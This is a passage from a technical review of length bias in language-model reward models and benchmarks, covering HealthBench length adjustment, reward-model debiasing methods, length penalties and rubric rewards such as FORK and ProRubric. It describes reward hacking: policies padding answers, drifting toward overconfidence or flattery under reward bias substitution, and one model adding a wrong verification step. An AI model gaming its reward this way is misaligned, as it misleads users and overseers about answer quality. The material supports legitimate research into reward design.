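Extra text probably also brings diminishing returns, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. If so, a linear adjustment corrects too little for the first few hundred characters of elaboration, which usually raise the score most, and too much for later ones. Three verbosity levels per model are too few to estimate such a curve reliably.

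The choice of 2,000 characters as the neutral length doesn't affect the ranking, because moving it to 1,000 would lower every model's HealthBench score by about 6 points. It does affect comparisons between adjusted and unadjusted scores.

### Systems designed around the penalty

Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) appear to have made such a comparison in *MDIA*. MDIA is a medical system in which several language-model agents gather evidence, route the case to a specialist component and write the answer. The component that writes the final answer has a target length of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and a hard limit of 4,000. The system scored 62.7 on HealthBench Professional, which Cruz and Rey-Blanco compare with 59.0 for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 for GPT-5.4.

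Their scoring formula divides the points earned by the points available and has no length term. But the 48.1 for GPT-5.4 is the length-adjusted score in OpenAI's system card, where the raw score is 51.9. The figure for ChatGPT for Clinicians is probably adjusted too.

Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a page that tracks published results, lists an average of 2,789 characters for this version of MDIA. OpenAI's rule would subtract 2.3 points, leaving 60.4. The lead over GPT-5.4 would fall from 14.6 points to 12.3, which is still large, and the lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians would fall from 3.7 points to 1.4. Cruz and Rey-Blanco already treated the 3.7-point lead as tentative, because they estimated the sampling error at about 2.3 points.

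The development of MDIA also shows that shortening answers doesn't have to lower the raw score. Wizwand lists an earlier version at 61.7 points and 4,383 characters. The later version, which added the length-aware writing step and a final check, scored one raw point higher while writing 36% less. After adjustment the gain would be 5.7 points, from 54.7 to 60.4. Most of that gain comes from the smaller length penalty, but the higher raw score shows that the removed text had not been adding points overall. The final check may also have helped, so the improvement can't be credited to brevity alone.

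Between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average length of responses on HealthBench fell by 58%, and the raw score, before adjusting for length, fell by 8.6 points. OpenAI doesn't mention the length penalty in the prompts, so the models can't adapt to it during the test. But developers know the rule and can train or select models for the adjusted score. The figures don't show whether OpenAI did this or was responding to users who wanted shorter answers.

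A developer who optimized for the adjusted score would first remove padding, which adds no points. After that, the cuts that lose the fewest points would be true statements that the rubric rarely tests. The adjusted score would rise in both cases, so to detect the loss of true statements, evaluators would need clinicians to read the long and short answers and say what was missing.

Other details of an evaluation can affect a score as much as the length adjustment does. Of the 525 conversations in HealthBench Professional, 115 contain a follow-up message from the user. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco gave an earlier version of MDIA the whole conversation instead of only the last message, its score rose by 5.0 points with one grader and 6.3 with another. Both gains are more than twice the 2.3 points that OpenAI's rule would subtract from the final version's score, but smaller than the 7.0 points it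 would subtract from that of the version whose responses averaged 4,383 characters.

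## Removing length from a reward model

Adjusting a benchmark for length changes how people compare finished models, but a policy trained against a length-biased reward model will still learn to write longer responses. Developers can correct the reward model by changing its training data or structure, or by adjusting its scores after training. The last option takes the least compute because it requires no retraining.

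### Pairs that change one thing at a time

In ordinary preference data, longer responses usually have more content. To separate length from content, *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses a language model to write counterfactual pairs.

In some pairs, the two answers have the same content but different lengths. For example, the 21-word sleep reply might be paired with a 60-word version that gives the same three tips in longer sentences. In other pairs, the answers are equally long but differ in content, as when "have no caffeine after lunch" is replaced with "drink strong coffee after dinner". The model changes content by adding or removing detail, substituting information or turning figurative expressions into literal ones. Kim and colleagues sort answers into five groups, from very short to very long, and treat answers in the same group as equally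 long.

They then look for training pairs in which length determines the reward model's preference. For answers *A* and *B*, they write *K* versions of each at other lengths, then compare each version of *A* with the original *B* and each version of *B* with the original *A*. If the reward model's preference flips in more than *K* of these 2*K* comparisons, they mark the pair as biased. Finally, they retrain the reward model on selected counterfactual pairs. They report less length bias in the rewards and more concise answers from the policy.

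Kim and colleagues argue that a reward model trained repeatedly on pairs of equal length has to base its preferences on content, and that its sensitivity to length will therefore fade. But a pair of equal length contains no information about how much length should count, so it can only reduce the weight on length indirectly. The earlier linear example shows the difference. When content was hard to read, the best weights on content and length solved 5*a* + *b* = 1 and *a* + 2*b* = 1, which gave length a weight of 0.44. Adding an equal amount of data in which every answer has average length changes the equations to

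$$10a + b = 2, \qquad a + 2b = 1$$

and the weight on length only falls to 0.42. Suppose the extra data instead consist of pairs with the same content and different lengths, labelled as ties. If the squared difference in length averages 2, which is the variance of length in the example, the equations become

$$5a + b = 1, \qquad a + 4b = 1$$

and the weight falls to 0.21. A real reward model may also learn to read content better from the equal-length pairs, which would help more than the example suggests. Still, same-content pairs address the bias more directly.

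The method also assumes that any preference between answers of equal length reflects the quality of their content, but the answers may differ in tone or layout too. If the language model writes the more detailed versions in a more confident tone, the retrained reward model could learn to reward confidence.

### A separate output for length

Other corrections keep the preference data and change the reward model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the model two outputs, a quality score *r*_Q and a length score *r*_L. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer people chose, while an additional loss pushes the scores apart:

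$$\big|\rho(r_Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r_L, \ell) + \big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|$$

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, ℓ is the number of tokens, and *W*_Q and *W*_L are the weights that turn the model's internal representation into the two scores. The first term penalizes any correlation between quality score and length, the second rewards a correlation between length score and length, and the third keeps the two sets of weights at right angles. The model could satisfy the first and third terms by setting *W*_Q to zero, so the researchers fix the size of the weights. After training, they discard the length score and use only *r*_Q as the policy's reward.

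They trained this model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The correlation between the quality score and length was −0.03, and accuracy on held-out pairs was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. The method looks almost completely successful at removing length, with very little loss of accuracy.

Accuracy is less reassuring when the pairs are split by which answer people preferred. It fell from 86.8% to 82.4% when they had preferred the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% when they had preferred the shorter one, which is still worse than guessing. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that the ordinary reward model favoured the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and the corrected one in about 73%. The loss targets the correlation across a batch of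 mixed prompts, so a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt can remain.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge policies whose answers had similar average lengths. Policies trained with the corrected reward did better at nearly every length, even against others trained with a length penalty and more tuning. Eight college students also preferred the answers from the corrected reward's policies at all three lengths tested. These results are more convincing than an ordinary win rate because the comparisons controlled for length.

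### Fitting a curve

A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, but the relation between length and reward may be curved. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* therefore uses a method called FiMi-RM, which learns the shape of the relation before removing it.

The researchers first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. They then train a small network that sees only the number of tokens in an answer and outputs a number *f*(ℓ), adjusting it until *f*(ℓ) correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. In the last stage, they train the reward model again with the loss

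$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \big|\rho\big(r, f(\ell)\big)\big|$$

so that it keeps predicting people's choices while its rewards stop following the curve. Because the reward model could escape one curve by developing another, the two networks take turns, with eight training steps each.

Some algebra shows where this process leads. The function of length that correlates best with the reward is the average reward at each length, *m*(ℓ), up to a change of scale. Its covariance with the reward equals its own variance:

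$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(r, m(\ell)\big) = \operatorname{Var}\big(m(\ell)\big)$$

The correlation can therefore be zero only if *m*(ℓ) is constant, so that short, medium and long answers all get the same average reward.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, the fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases falls slightly. Subtracting a fixed amount per token would therefore correct the reward too little for short answers and too much for long ones. Hu and colleagues found that information also increases more slowly as answers grow, so a reward model that scored only information could produce a similar curve. The flattening therefore doesn't show that the first 100 tokens earn an undeserved bonus.

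The table compares FiMi-RM with an ordinary reward model and a reimplementation of the two-output method. The last column is calculated from the other columns and the share of test pairs in which people preferred the longer answer (58%).

| Reward model | Accuracy overall | When people chose the longer answer | When people chose the shorter answer | Favours the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
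| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two outputs | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Gemma2-9B, two outputs | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

FiMi-RM favours the longer answer about as often as people did, and somewhat less often with Gemma. Matching the human rate doesn't prove that it favours the longer answer in the right pairs, but its overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that it replaced much of its reliance on length with something equally predictive.

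The researchers also used each reward model to relabel 8,000 preference pairs and trained policies on them with DPO. With Qwen, answers averaged 174 tokens when the labels came from FiMi-RM and 254 when they came from the ordinary reward model. The win rate judged by GPT-4, without correction for length, was 67.3% with FiMi-RM's labels and 61.7% with the ordinary ones. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, a higher win rate for much shorter ones is good evidence that training on the ordinary labels had led the policy to pad its answers.

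### Editing the reward model's activations

Someone who has downloaded a reward model may not want to retrain it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* proposes CIRM, which changes a small share of the model's neurons whenever the model scores an answer.

The method starts with 500 examples from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. For each neuron, it calculates the correlation between the neuron's activation and the length of the answer, then selects the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. It repeats this for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the prompt. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM sets the selected neurons to their median values, written *m*\*, so the comparison between two answers becomes

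$$r(x, y_1; m^*) - r(x, y_2; m^*)$$

The selected neurons then contribute the same values for a long answer as for a short one. In one example, the reward model FsfairX scored a long, well-formatted explanation of autumn leaves slightly above a short, correct one, even though the long answer included an invented "autumn hormone". After the change, the correct answer scored higher.

CIRM's benchmark results are much less impressive. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, it raised accuracy from 89.34% to 89.42% for one reward model and from 77.93% to 78.02% for FsfairX, or about one more correct pair in every thousand. Subtracting 0.001 points per character from FsfairX's scores raised its accuracy on these pairs to 85.12%. This lowered accuracy on pairs where the better answer was longer from 95.14% to 93.45%, but overall accuracy still rose from 86.68% to 89.67%, compared with 86.80%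 for CIRM. The paper presents CIRM's lack of a trade-off as an advantage, but CIRM may have avoided one mainly because it hardly changed the model's preference for length.

CIRM did help in training, raising Llama 3 8B's win rate from 47.5% to 50.1% when the policy was trained on labels from the smaller reward model. But the answers averaged 2,201 characters with CIRM and 2,193 without it, so the improvement didn't come from brevity.

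A neuron can also correlate with length because it detects content. Fein and colleagues reduce this problem by looking for a direction in the model's activations that separates answers with the same content. They use the mathematics solutions from their padding test, where each correct solution has a concise and a verbose version. Each answer gives a list of numbers **h** just before the model computes its reward. They average these lists for 500 examples of each kind, subtract the concise average from the verbose one and scale the result to length 1. Calling this direction **p**, they remove it from every new answer:

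$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

If the reward is a weighted sum **w**ᵀ**h**, as in the standard design, this subtracts (**p**ᵀ**h**)(**w**ᵀ**p**) from it. The sign of **w**ᵀ**p** shows whether the model rewards or penalizes verbosity, so the same procedure can correct either fault.

The table shows how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one of ordinary length, before and after the correction.

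| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The correction nearly closed the gap for DeBERTa, but only by making it equally bad at both tasks, since it had never been able to judge these solutions. For three of the four newer models, the correction recovered most of the accuracy they had lost on verbose solutions and left their accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was small and not statistically significant.

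The length correction slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broader benchmark, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The largest drops were about two points, for DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B.

Fein and colleagues also tested open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, where each reward model was used to choose the best of 64 answers. They found new directions for this test by comparing the longest and shortest answers to the same prompt. Removing these directions reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five reward models, the answers chosen after the correction beat those chosen before it by length-controlled win rate. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose new choices won only 46.2% of the time, although its correlation moved from −0.06 to −0.01. The longest and shortest answers to an open-ended question usually differ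 in content too, so the removed direction may have included some of what made an answer good.

### When the question needs a long answer

A week of dinner recipes requires a longer answer than the freezing point of water. A reward model that ignores length might accept a meal plan that stops on Wednesday, but only if it also fails to detect the missing dinners. Because reward models assess content imperfectly, removing length reduces their accuracy somewhat, as the linear example showed, but makes the reward harder to exploit.

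Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found that earlier corrections often went too far and performed badly afterwards. Their reply is to restore length according to the question. They add a component that analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward to suit it. In the notation of the two-output model, the idea is roughly

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

with *w*(*x*) near zero for the freezing point and larger for the dinner plan. This is more sensible than applying one correction to every prompt. However, *w* depends only on the question, so wherever it is large, padding earns the same credit as extra recipes. If the model learns *w* from ordinary preference data, *w* may also be large simply because raters favoured long answers to that kind of question.

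*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai et al., 2026) trains the reward model to distinguish an instruction about length from the quality of the answer. Suppose a user asks for sleep advice in under 50 words. A thorough 200-word reply breaks that instruction, but it might be the best reply if the user had set no limit. Because changing only the instruction can change the right verdict, the model has to treat length as something the user requested and not as a sign of quality. Kim and colleagues object that the pairs used in such training are only loosely controlled. The approach also gives less guidance on the many prompts that don't mention length, where the right amount of detail has to be inferred.

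### When another bias takes over

Correcting a reward model's length bias can make a policy worse, even when the correction succeeds. Lamparth and colleagues describe one way this happens, which they call reward bias substitution. When length no longer raises the reward, training pushes the policy harder towards another feature that does.

Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length and one for each standard deviation of expressed confidence. The two have a correlation of −0.6 in the policy's answers, because hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" add words. If the features are normally distributed and β = 1, optimization shifts each feature's average by its own reward plus the correlation times the other feature's reward.

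| | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| After removing length from the reward | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Confidence rises much more after the correction, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. The reward for length had limited the rise by rewarding the policy for keeping its hedges.

The result depends on the policy. If length and confidence were uncorrelated, confidence would shift by 1.0 both before and after the correction. If their correlation were +0.6, the shift would fall from 1.6 to 1.0, and the correction would reduce both biases. The reward model and the correction are the same in all three cases, so their scores on a fixed set of test answers would be too. Lamparth and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a tester can't distinguish the outcomes from such scores, even knowing the true quality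 of every test answer.

They classify the outcomes by what happens to true quality and to the other spurious features once the policy has been trained.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| Unchanged | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

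To produce a substitution in practice, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
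| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the larger penalty, answers were 17% shorter than without one, but the policy got many more trivia questions wrong. Its stated confidence rose slightly and became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty produced none of these changes, so the penalty must have caused them.

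The experiment gives stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than that confidence was the reason. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while trivia accuracy fell by 15. The researchers didn't test whether the policy earned more reward by sounding confident, or measure whether it refused more questions. The size of the harm is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the larger penalty is 29–52%. The experiment covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

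Separate evidence makes the explanation plausible. Fein and colleagues found that adding an expression of uncertainty to correct answers lowered the same reward model's accuracy by 27 points on average. A policy that drops its hedges therefore gains from both the reward model and the smaller length penalty.

Rewarding brevity could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the GRPO experiment, however, the policy didn't become significantly more likely to give in when a user challenged its answer.

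They also retested *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), which fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval answers, this cut the average correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But for one reward model, the correlation within prompts went from 0.09 to −0.23, so the correction replaced a slight preference for long answers with a stronger one for short answers. On mathematics problems, one reward model's choices became 3.6 points less accurate. Nobody measured the other features, so either overcorrection or substitution could explain these failures. The retest favoured the direction-removal method of Fein and colleagues, but the two papers share several authors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

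Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference learning. None reported enough about the trained policy's other features to rule out that it had replaced the targeted bias with another, though this may not have happened in all of them.

Substitution requires the reward model to overvalue some other feature that is linked to length in the policy's own answers. It also requires enough optimization for the policy to move towards that feature. Correcting several biases at once leaves fewer biases for the policy to exploit, but it doesn't protect against a feature that nobody thought to measure.

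If quality falls after a correction, Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying only part of it, say a quarter, half or three-quarters, and training a policy with each version. If one of these policies is better than the one trained without the correction, the full correction was too strong. If none is, length probably gave the reward model information about quality that it could not get any other way.

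## Penalising length or unneeded content during training

Developers can also adjust the reward the policy receives for each answer without changing the reward model. They can penalise every token, or only content that is wrong or unneeded. The second approach discourages useful detail less, but a judge has to decide what the reader needs.

### A charge for every token

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount λ for each of the answer's ℓ tokens:

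$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\ell$$

The earlier reward model gives one point per sleep tip and 0.003 points per word. A penalty of 0.003 points per word exactly cancels the bonus for filler, but a higher penalty also discourages tips. Adding a tip that takes *n* words raises the total reward only if the penalty per word is below 0.003 + 1/*n*. That limit is 0.053 for a 20-word tip but only 0.0055 for one that needs 400 words of explanation. As the penalty rises, the policy first drops the tips that take longest to explain, however important they are, and ends up with a short list of tips with little explanation.

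The larger penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment also lowered the policy's trivia accuracy by 15 points, possibly through reward bias substitution.

Some penalties apply only beyond a threshold. In the rubric-trained runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, answers longer than 4,096 tokens lost reward, up to 0.5 points at 8,192 tokens. The average answer still grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. At roughly four characters per token, 11,700 characters is about 2,900 tokens, so most answers probably never reached the threshold.

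DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so Park and colleagues built the charge into its loss. With a charge of α points per token, the best policy under the standard objective is proportional to π_ref *e*^((*r* − αℓ)/β). Solving this for *r* and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss of length-regularised DPO:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r) + \alpha(\ell_c - \ell_r)\big)$$

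Here *r*_θ is DPO's implicit reward, and *c* and *r* mark the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the rater's choice, and the policy learns less from the pair. Suppose α is 0.01 and the answers differ by 50 tokens. At the start of training, the pair gets a weight of 0.38 in the update if the chosen answer is longer and 0.62 if it is shorter. Ordinary DPO gives it a weight of 0.5 in either case. Park and colleagues report that their method prevents the policy from exploiting length while maintaining quality.

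### Reasoning length in the audio experiments

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) combined a length penalty with a rubric reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to listen to a recording, reason in writing and then pick an answer from a list. The final reply was a single letter, so the penalty applied to the reasoning text. The runs show how the penalty and the rubric reward conflict, but not how much information readers lose when a reply gets shorter.

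The reward for an attempt with ℓ tokens of reasoning was

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + \delta\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{256}\right)$$

with δ = 0.15 in the final version. At that setting, 100 tokens cost about 0.06 points. With five rubric criteria, the average criterion was worth 0.1 points, so it paid to meet one if this took fewer than about 170 tokens.

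Without the penalty, the rubric reward made the reasoning grow unsteadily and finally increase sharply in length, whereas the penalty kept its length within a narrow range. In a third run, which rewarded only the right answer and the right format, the reasoning shrank almost to nothing. That run had no length penalty, so a penalty can't have caused the collapse. Yu and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to skip reasoning when only the answer counted. Average accuracy on three tests in that run was still 66.8%, compared with 60.8% before training and 69.9% for the full method.

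The evidence about setting the penalty too high comes from runs with different values of δ. The first two tests in the table have 1,000 questions each, and the third has 5,000.

| δ | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| 0.05 | 77.4% | 63.7% | 64.3% | 68.5% |
| 0.10 | 77.7% | 66.1% | 65.6% | 69.8% |
| 0.15 | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% | 69.9% |
| 0.20 | 77.2% | 64.4% | 64.7% | 68.8% |

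Yu and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy at 0.20 to the penalty compressing the reasoning too far. But accuracy fell by only 0.8 to 1.4 points on the three tests, and it was also slightly lower with the smallest penalty than with none. Differences this small could easily be noise. Yu and colleagues also chose δ using the same tests on which they report the final results, which probably makes the final version look slightly better than it is.

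### Telling the model how long to be

A fixed length penalty applies equally to every prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many prompts don't determine a right length. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on where the answer will appear. Its method therefore puts a word limit in the prompt and trains the model to stay within it.

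The method builds its training data from ordinary preference pairs. Suppose raters compared a 200-word and a 60-word answer to the sleep question and preferred the longer one. The method makes two new pairs from this one. In the first, the prompt allows 210 words, and the long answer still wins. In the second, the prompt allows a random number of words between 60 and 200, say 120, and the short answer wins because the long one exceeds the limit. If raters had preferred the short answer, it would win in both new pairs. The method leaves out pairs whose answers differ by fewer than ten words, and uses DPO to train on the old and new pairs together.

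This produced 5,954 new pairs from 3,200 original ones. By the rule just described, 1,894 of the new pairs reverse the original verdict, so the model has to use the limit to predict every winner. (The paper gives 1,083 reversals, but that is the number of original pairs whose chosen answer was already shorter.) The shorter answer wins 68% of the new pairs, though, so a model could also do fairly well by writing less whenever there is a limit.

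Leading models in 2024 were poor at keeping to a length limit. For each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts, the limit was the length of the shortest of three strong models' ordinary answers. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded it 49% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 37% and Llama 3 70B 10%. The paper reports that its training method reduced violations and raised win rates when any answer over the limit counted as a loss.

An answer can obey the length limit and still be useless. When asked for help with handwriting in 20 words or less, the trained Llama 3 8B replied only, "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" Without a limit, it wrote 456 words. With a limit of 40 words, it recommended regular practice, attention to posture and grip, and guidelines or a light box. This advice would also have fit in 20 words.

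### Charging for unneeded sentences

Ryu and colleagues published FORK, a more selective penalty, in October 2026. It keeps the rubric but also checks whether each sentence of the answer is needed and correct.

A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings, headings and transitions. It then identifies which sentences help to meet each criterion. Every criterion has one point of credit, which these sentences share equally. If *K*ⱼ sentences serve criterion *j*, the credit of sentence *i* is

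$$c_i = \sum_{j\,:\,i \text{ serves } j} \frac{1}{K_j}$$

The judge sets a threshold for the whole answer, and a sentence counts as necessary if its credit reaches that threshold. Here is how four sentences on sleep would share credit under three criteria.

| Sentence | Wake time | Caffeine | Doctor | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get up at the same time every day, and have no caffeine after lunch. | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
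| A regular wake time keeps your schedule regular. | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| See a doctor if the trouble lasts more than a month. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People have wondered about sleep for centuries. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.75, only the first and third sentences are necessary. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, so it is 0.5 here. FORK combines precision and coverage using TREC's F score, with coverage replacing recall.

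With β = 1, that score is twice the product of precision and coverage, divided by their sum. The four sentences therefore score 0.67, and deleting the second and fourth raises the score to 1. The standard rubric reward would be 1 in both cases.

A simplified case shows how this changes the incentive to guess. Suppose a rubric has *M* equally weighted criteria, and *m* of the answer's *n* sentences each meet a different one. The score simplifies to

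$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,m}{n + \beta^2 M}$$

Adding a sentence raises the expected *F*_β only if the sentence's probability of being correct and meeting a new criterion exceeds *F*_β/(1 + β²), where *F*_β is the current score. An answer that meets 8 of 20 criteria in 8 sentences has an *F*₁ of 0.57, so a ninth sentence needs a probability of at least 29%. If the model instead adds 12 guesses, one for each missing criterion, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding, average coverage rises from 0.40 to 0.46, but average *F*₁ falls from 0.57 to 0.46.

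TREC's assessors could mark a fact as acceptable, which let a system include it without penalty. FORK is stricter here because it has no such category, so a true and useful warning lowers the score if the rubric omits it. The equal shares can also mislead, because three sentences that each give a different symptom from a required list get a third of a point each, the same as three sentences that all repeat one symptom.

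### What FORK did to medical answers

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts from RubricHub. GPT-5.4 then measured coverage and precision. In a separate comparison without the rubric, it also chose between each answer and the untrained model's.

| Reward | Characters | Coverage | Precision | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 2,432 | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
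| Standard rubric reward | 9,195 | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| Standard reward plus two general criteria | 8,457 | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% |
| General criteria applied to each sentence | 4,312 | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% |
| Judge's overall preference | 3,584 | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 3,533 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

FORK's answers were 45% longer than the untrained model's and covered 44% more of the rubric, so coverage per character hardly changed. The standard reward nearly quadrupled length, to 9,195 characters, and raised coverage by 58%. It might have lengthened answers further, but training capped them at 2,000 tokens, and they were probably already close to that cap.

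One of the printed answers shows what the extra text contained. Someone asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The model trained on the standard reward answered, signed off as "Qwen", and then started again under new headings. It recommended cetirizine, an antihistamine, in four places before the text broke off. In a physics example, a model given the same kind of training correctly calculated that a force did 2π units of work around a circle, but then added a verification step that wrongly claimed the force was conservative and the work should be zero.

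Adding the two general criteria against padding and error to the rubric barely helped. Giving more weight to existing absence-based criteria also did little, leaving answers at 9,106 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues had suggested trying both remedies next. When Ryu and colleagues instead applied the same two tests to each sentence, answers were less than half as long as under the standard reward, and the win rate rose to 44%. Each unneeded sentence lowers precision a little, whereas a pass-or-fail item penalises an answer only once, however many unneeded sentences it contains.

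They also checked how well FORK's credits identify unneeded sentences. They took 40 answers from the untrained model (723 sentences) and removed the sentences FORK marked as unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. The credits therefore identified text the rubric didn't reward, but readers might still miss some of it, because coverage measures only what is in the rubric.

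The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. With a different judge prompt, FORK's win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, while a variant whose precision criteria were written before training rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. Rewarding the judge's overall preference did almost as well as FORK on win rate, with answers of about the same length. FORK's clearest advantage over that simpler reward is that it scores five points higher on coverage.

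FORK didn't make answers more reliable than before training. GPT-5.4 rated their factual correctness at 4.81 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the untrained model and 3.77 for the standard reward. FORK's answer to the question about coughing lists fluticasone nasal spray as a prescription drug, although American pharmacies sell it over the counter. Completeness rose from 4.83 before training to 5.73.

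### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published a month before FORK, blames the way the reward adds criteria up. In a weighted sum, an answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the points with easier items. The paper's alternative, ProRubric, sorts a rubric into two to five groups, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if every criterion in it holds:

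$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here *I*ₖ is the set of criteria in group *k*, *q*ᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if not, and *w̃*ₖ is the group's total weight. Each group also has a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

In the earlier sleep apnea example, the short answer scored 0.5 and the long one, which never mentioned a sleep test, scored 0.7. Suppose the criteria are split into two groups, one containing the sleep test, the explanation, the driving warning, alcohol and sleeping on one side, and the other containing the remaining five. The short answer completes only the first group and the long one only the second, so both score 0.5. Grouping alone doesn't put the short answer ahead, because the group scores are still added together. Adding a failure clause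 for false claims about sleep to the second group would reduce the long answer's score to zero.

The paper trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. It measured coverage with criteria written for each prompt. For appropriateness, it used criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

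| Training | Characters | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the token limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 10,400 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Whole checklist judged with one score | 10,700 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Halving the token limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Tripling the weight of critical criteria within the ordinary sum, along with a few smaller changes, didn't help (25.3). The paper concludes that length is not the underlying cause of the loss.

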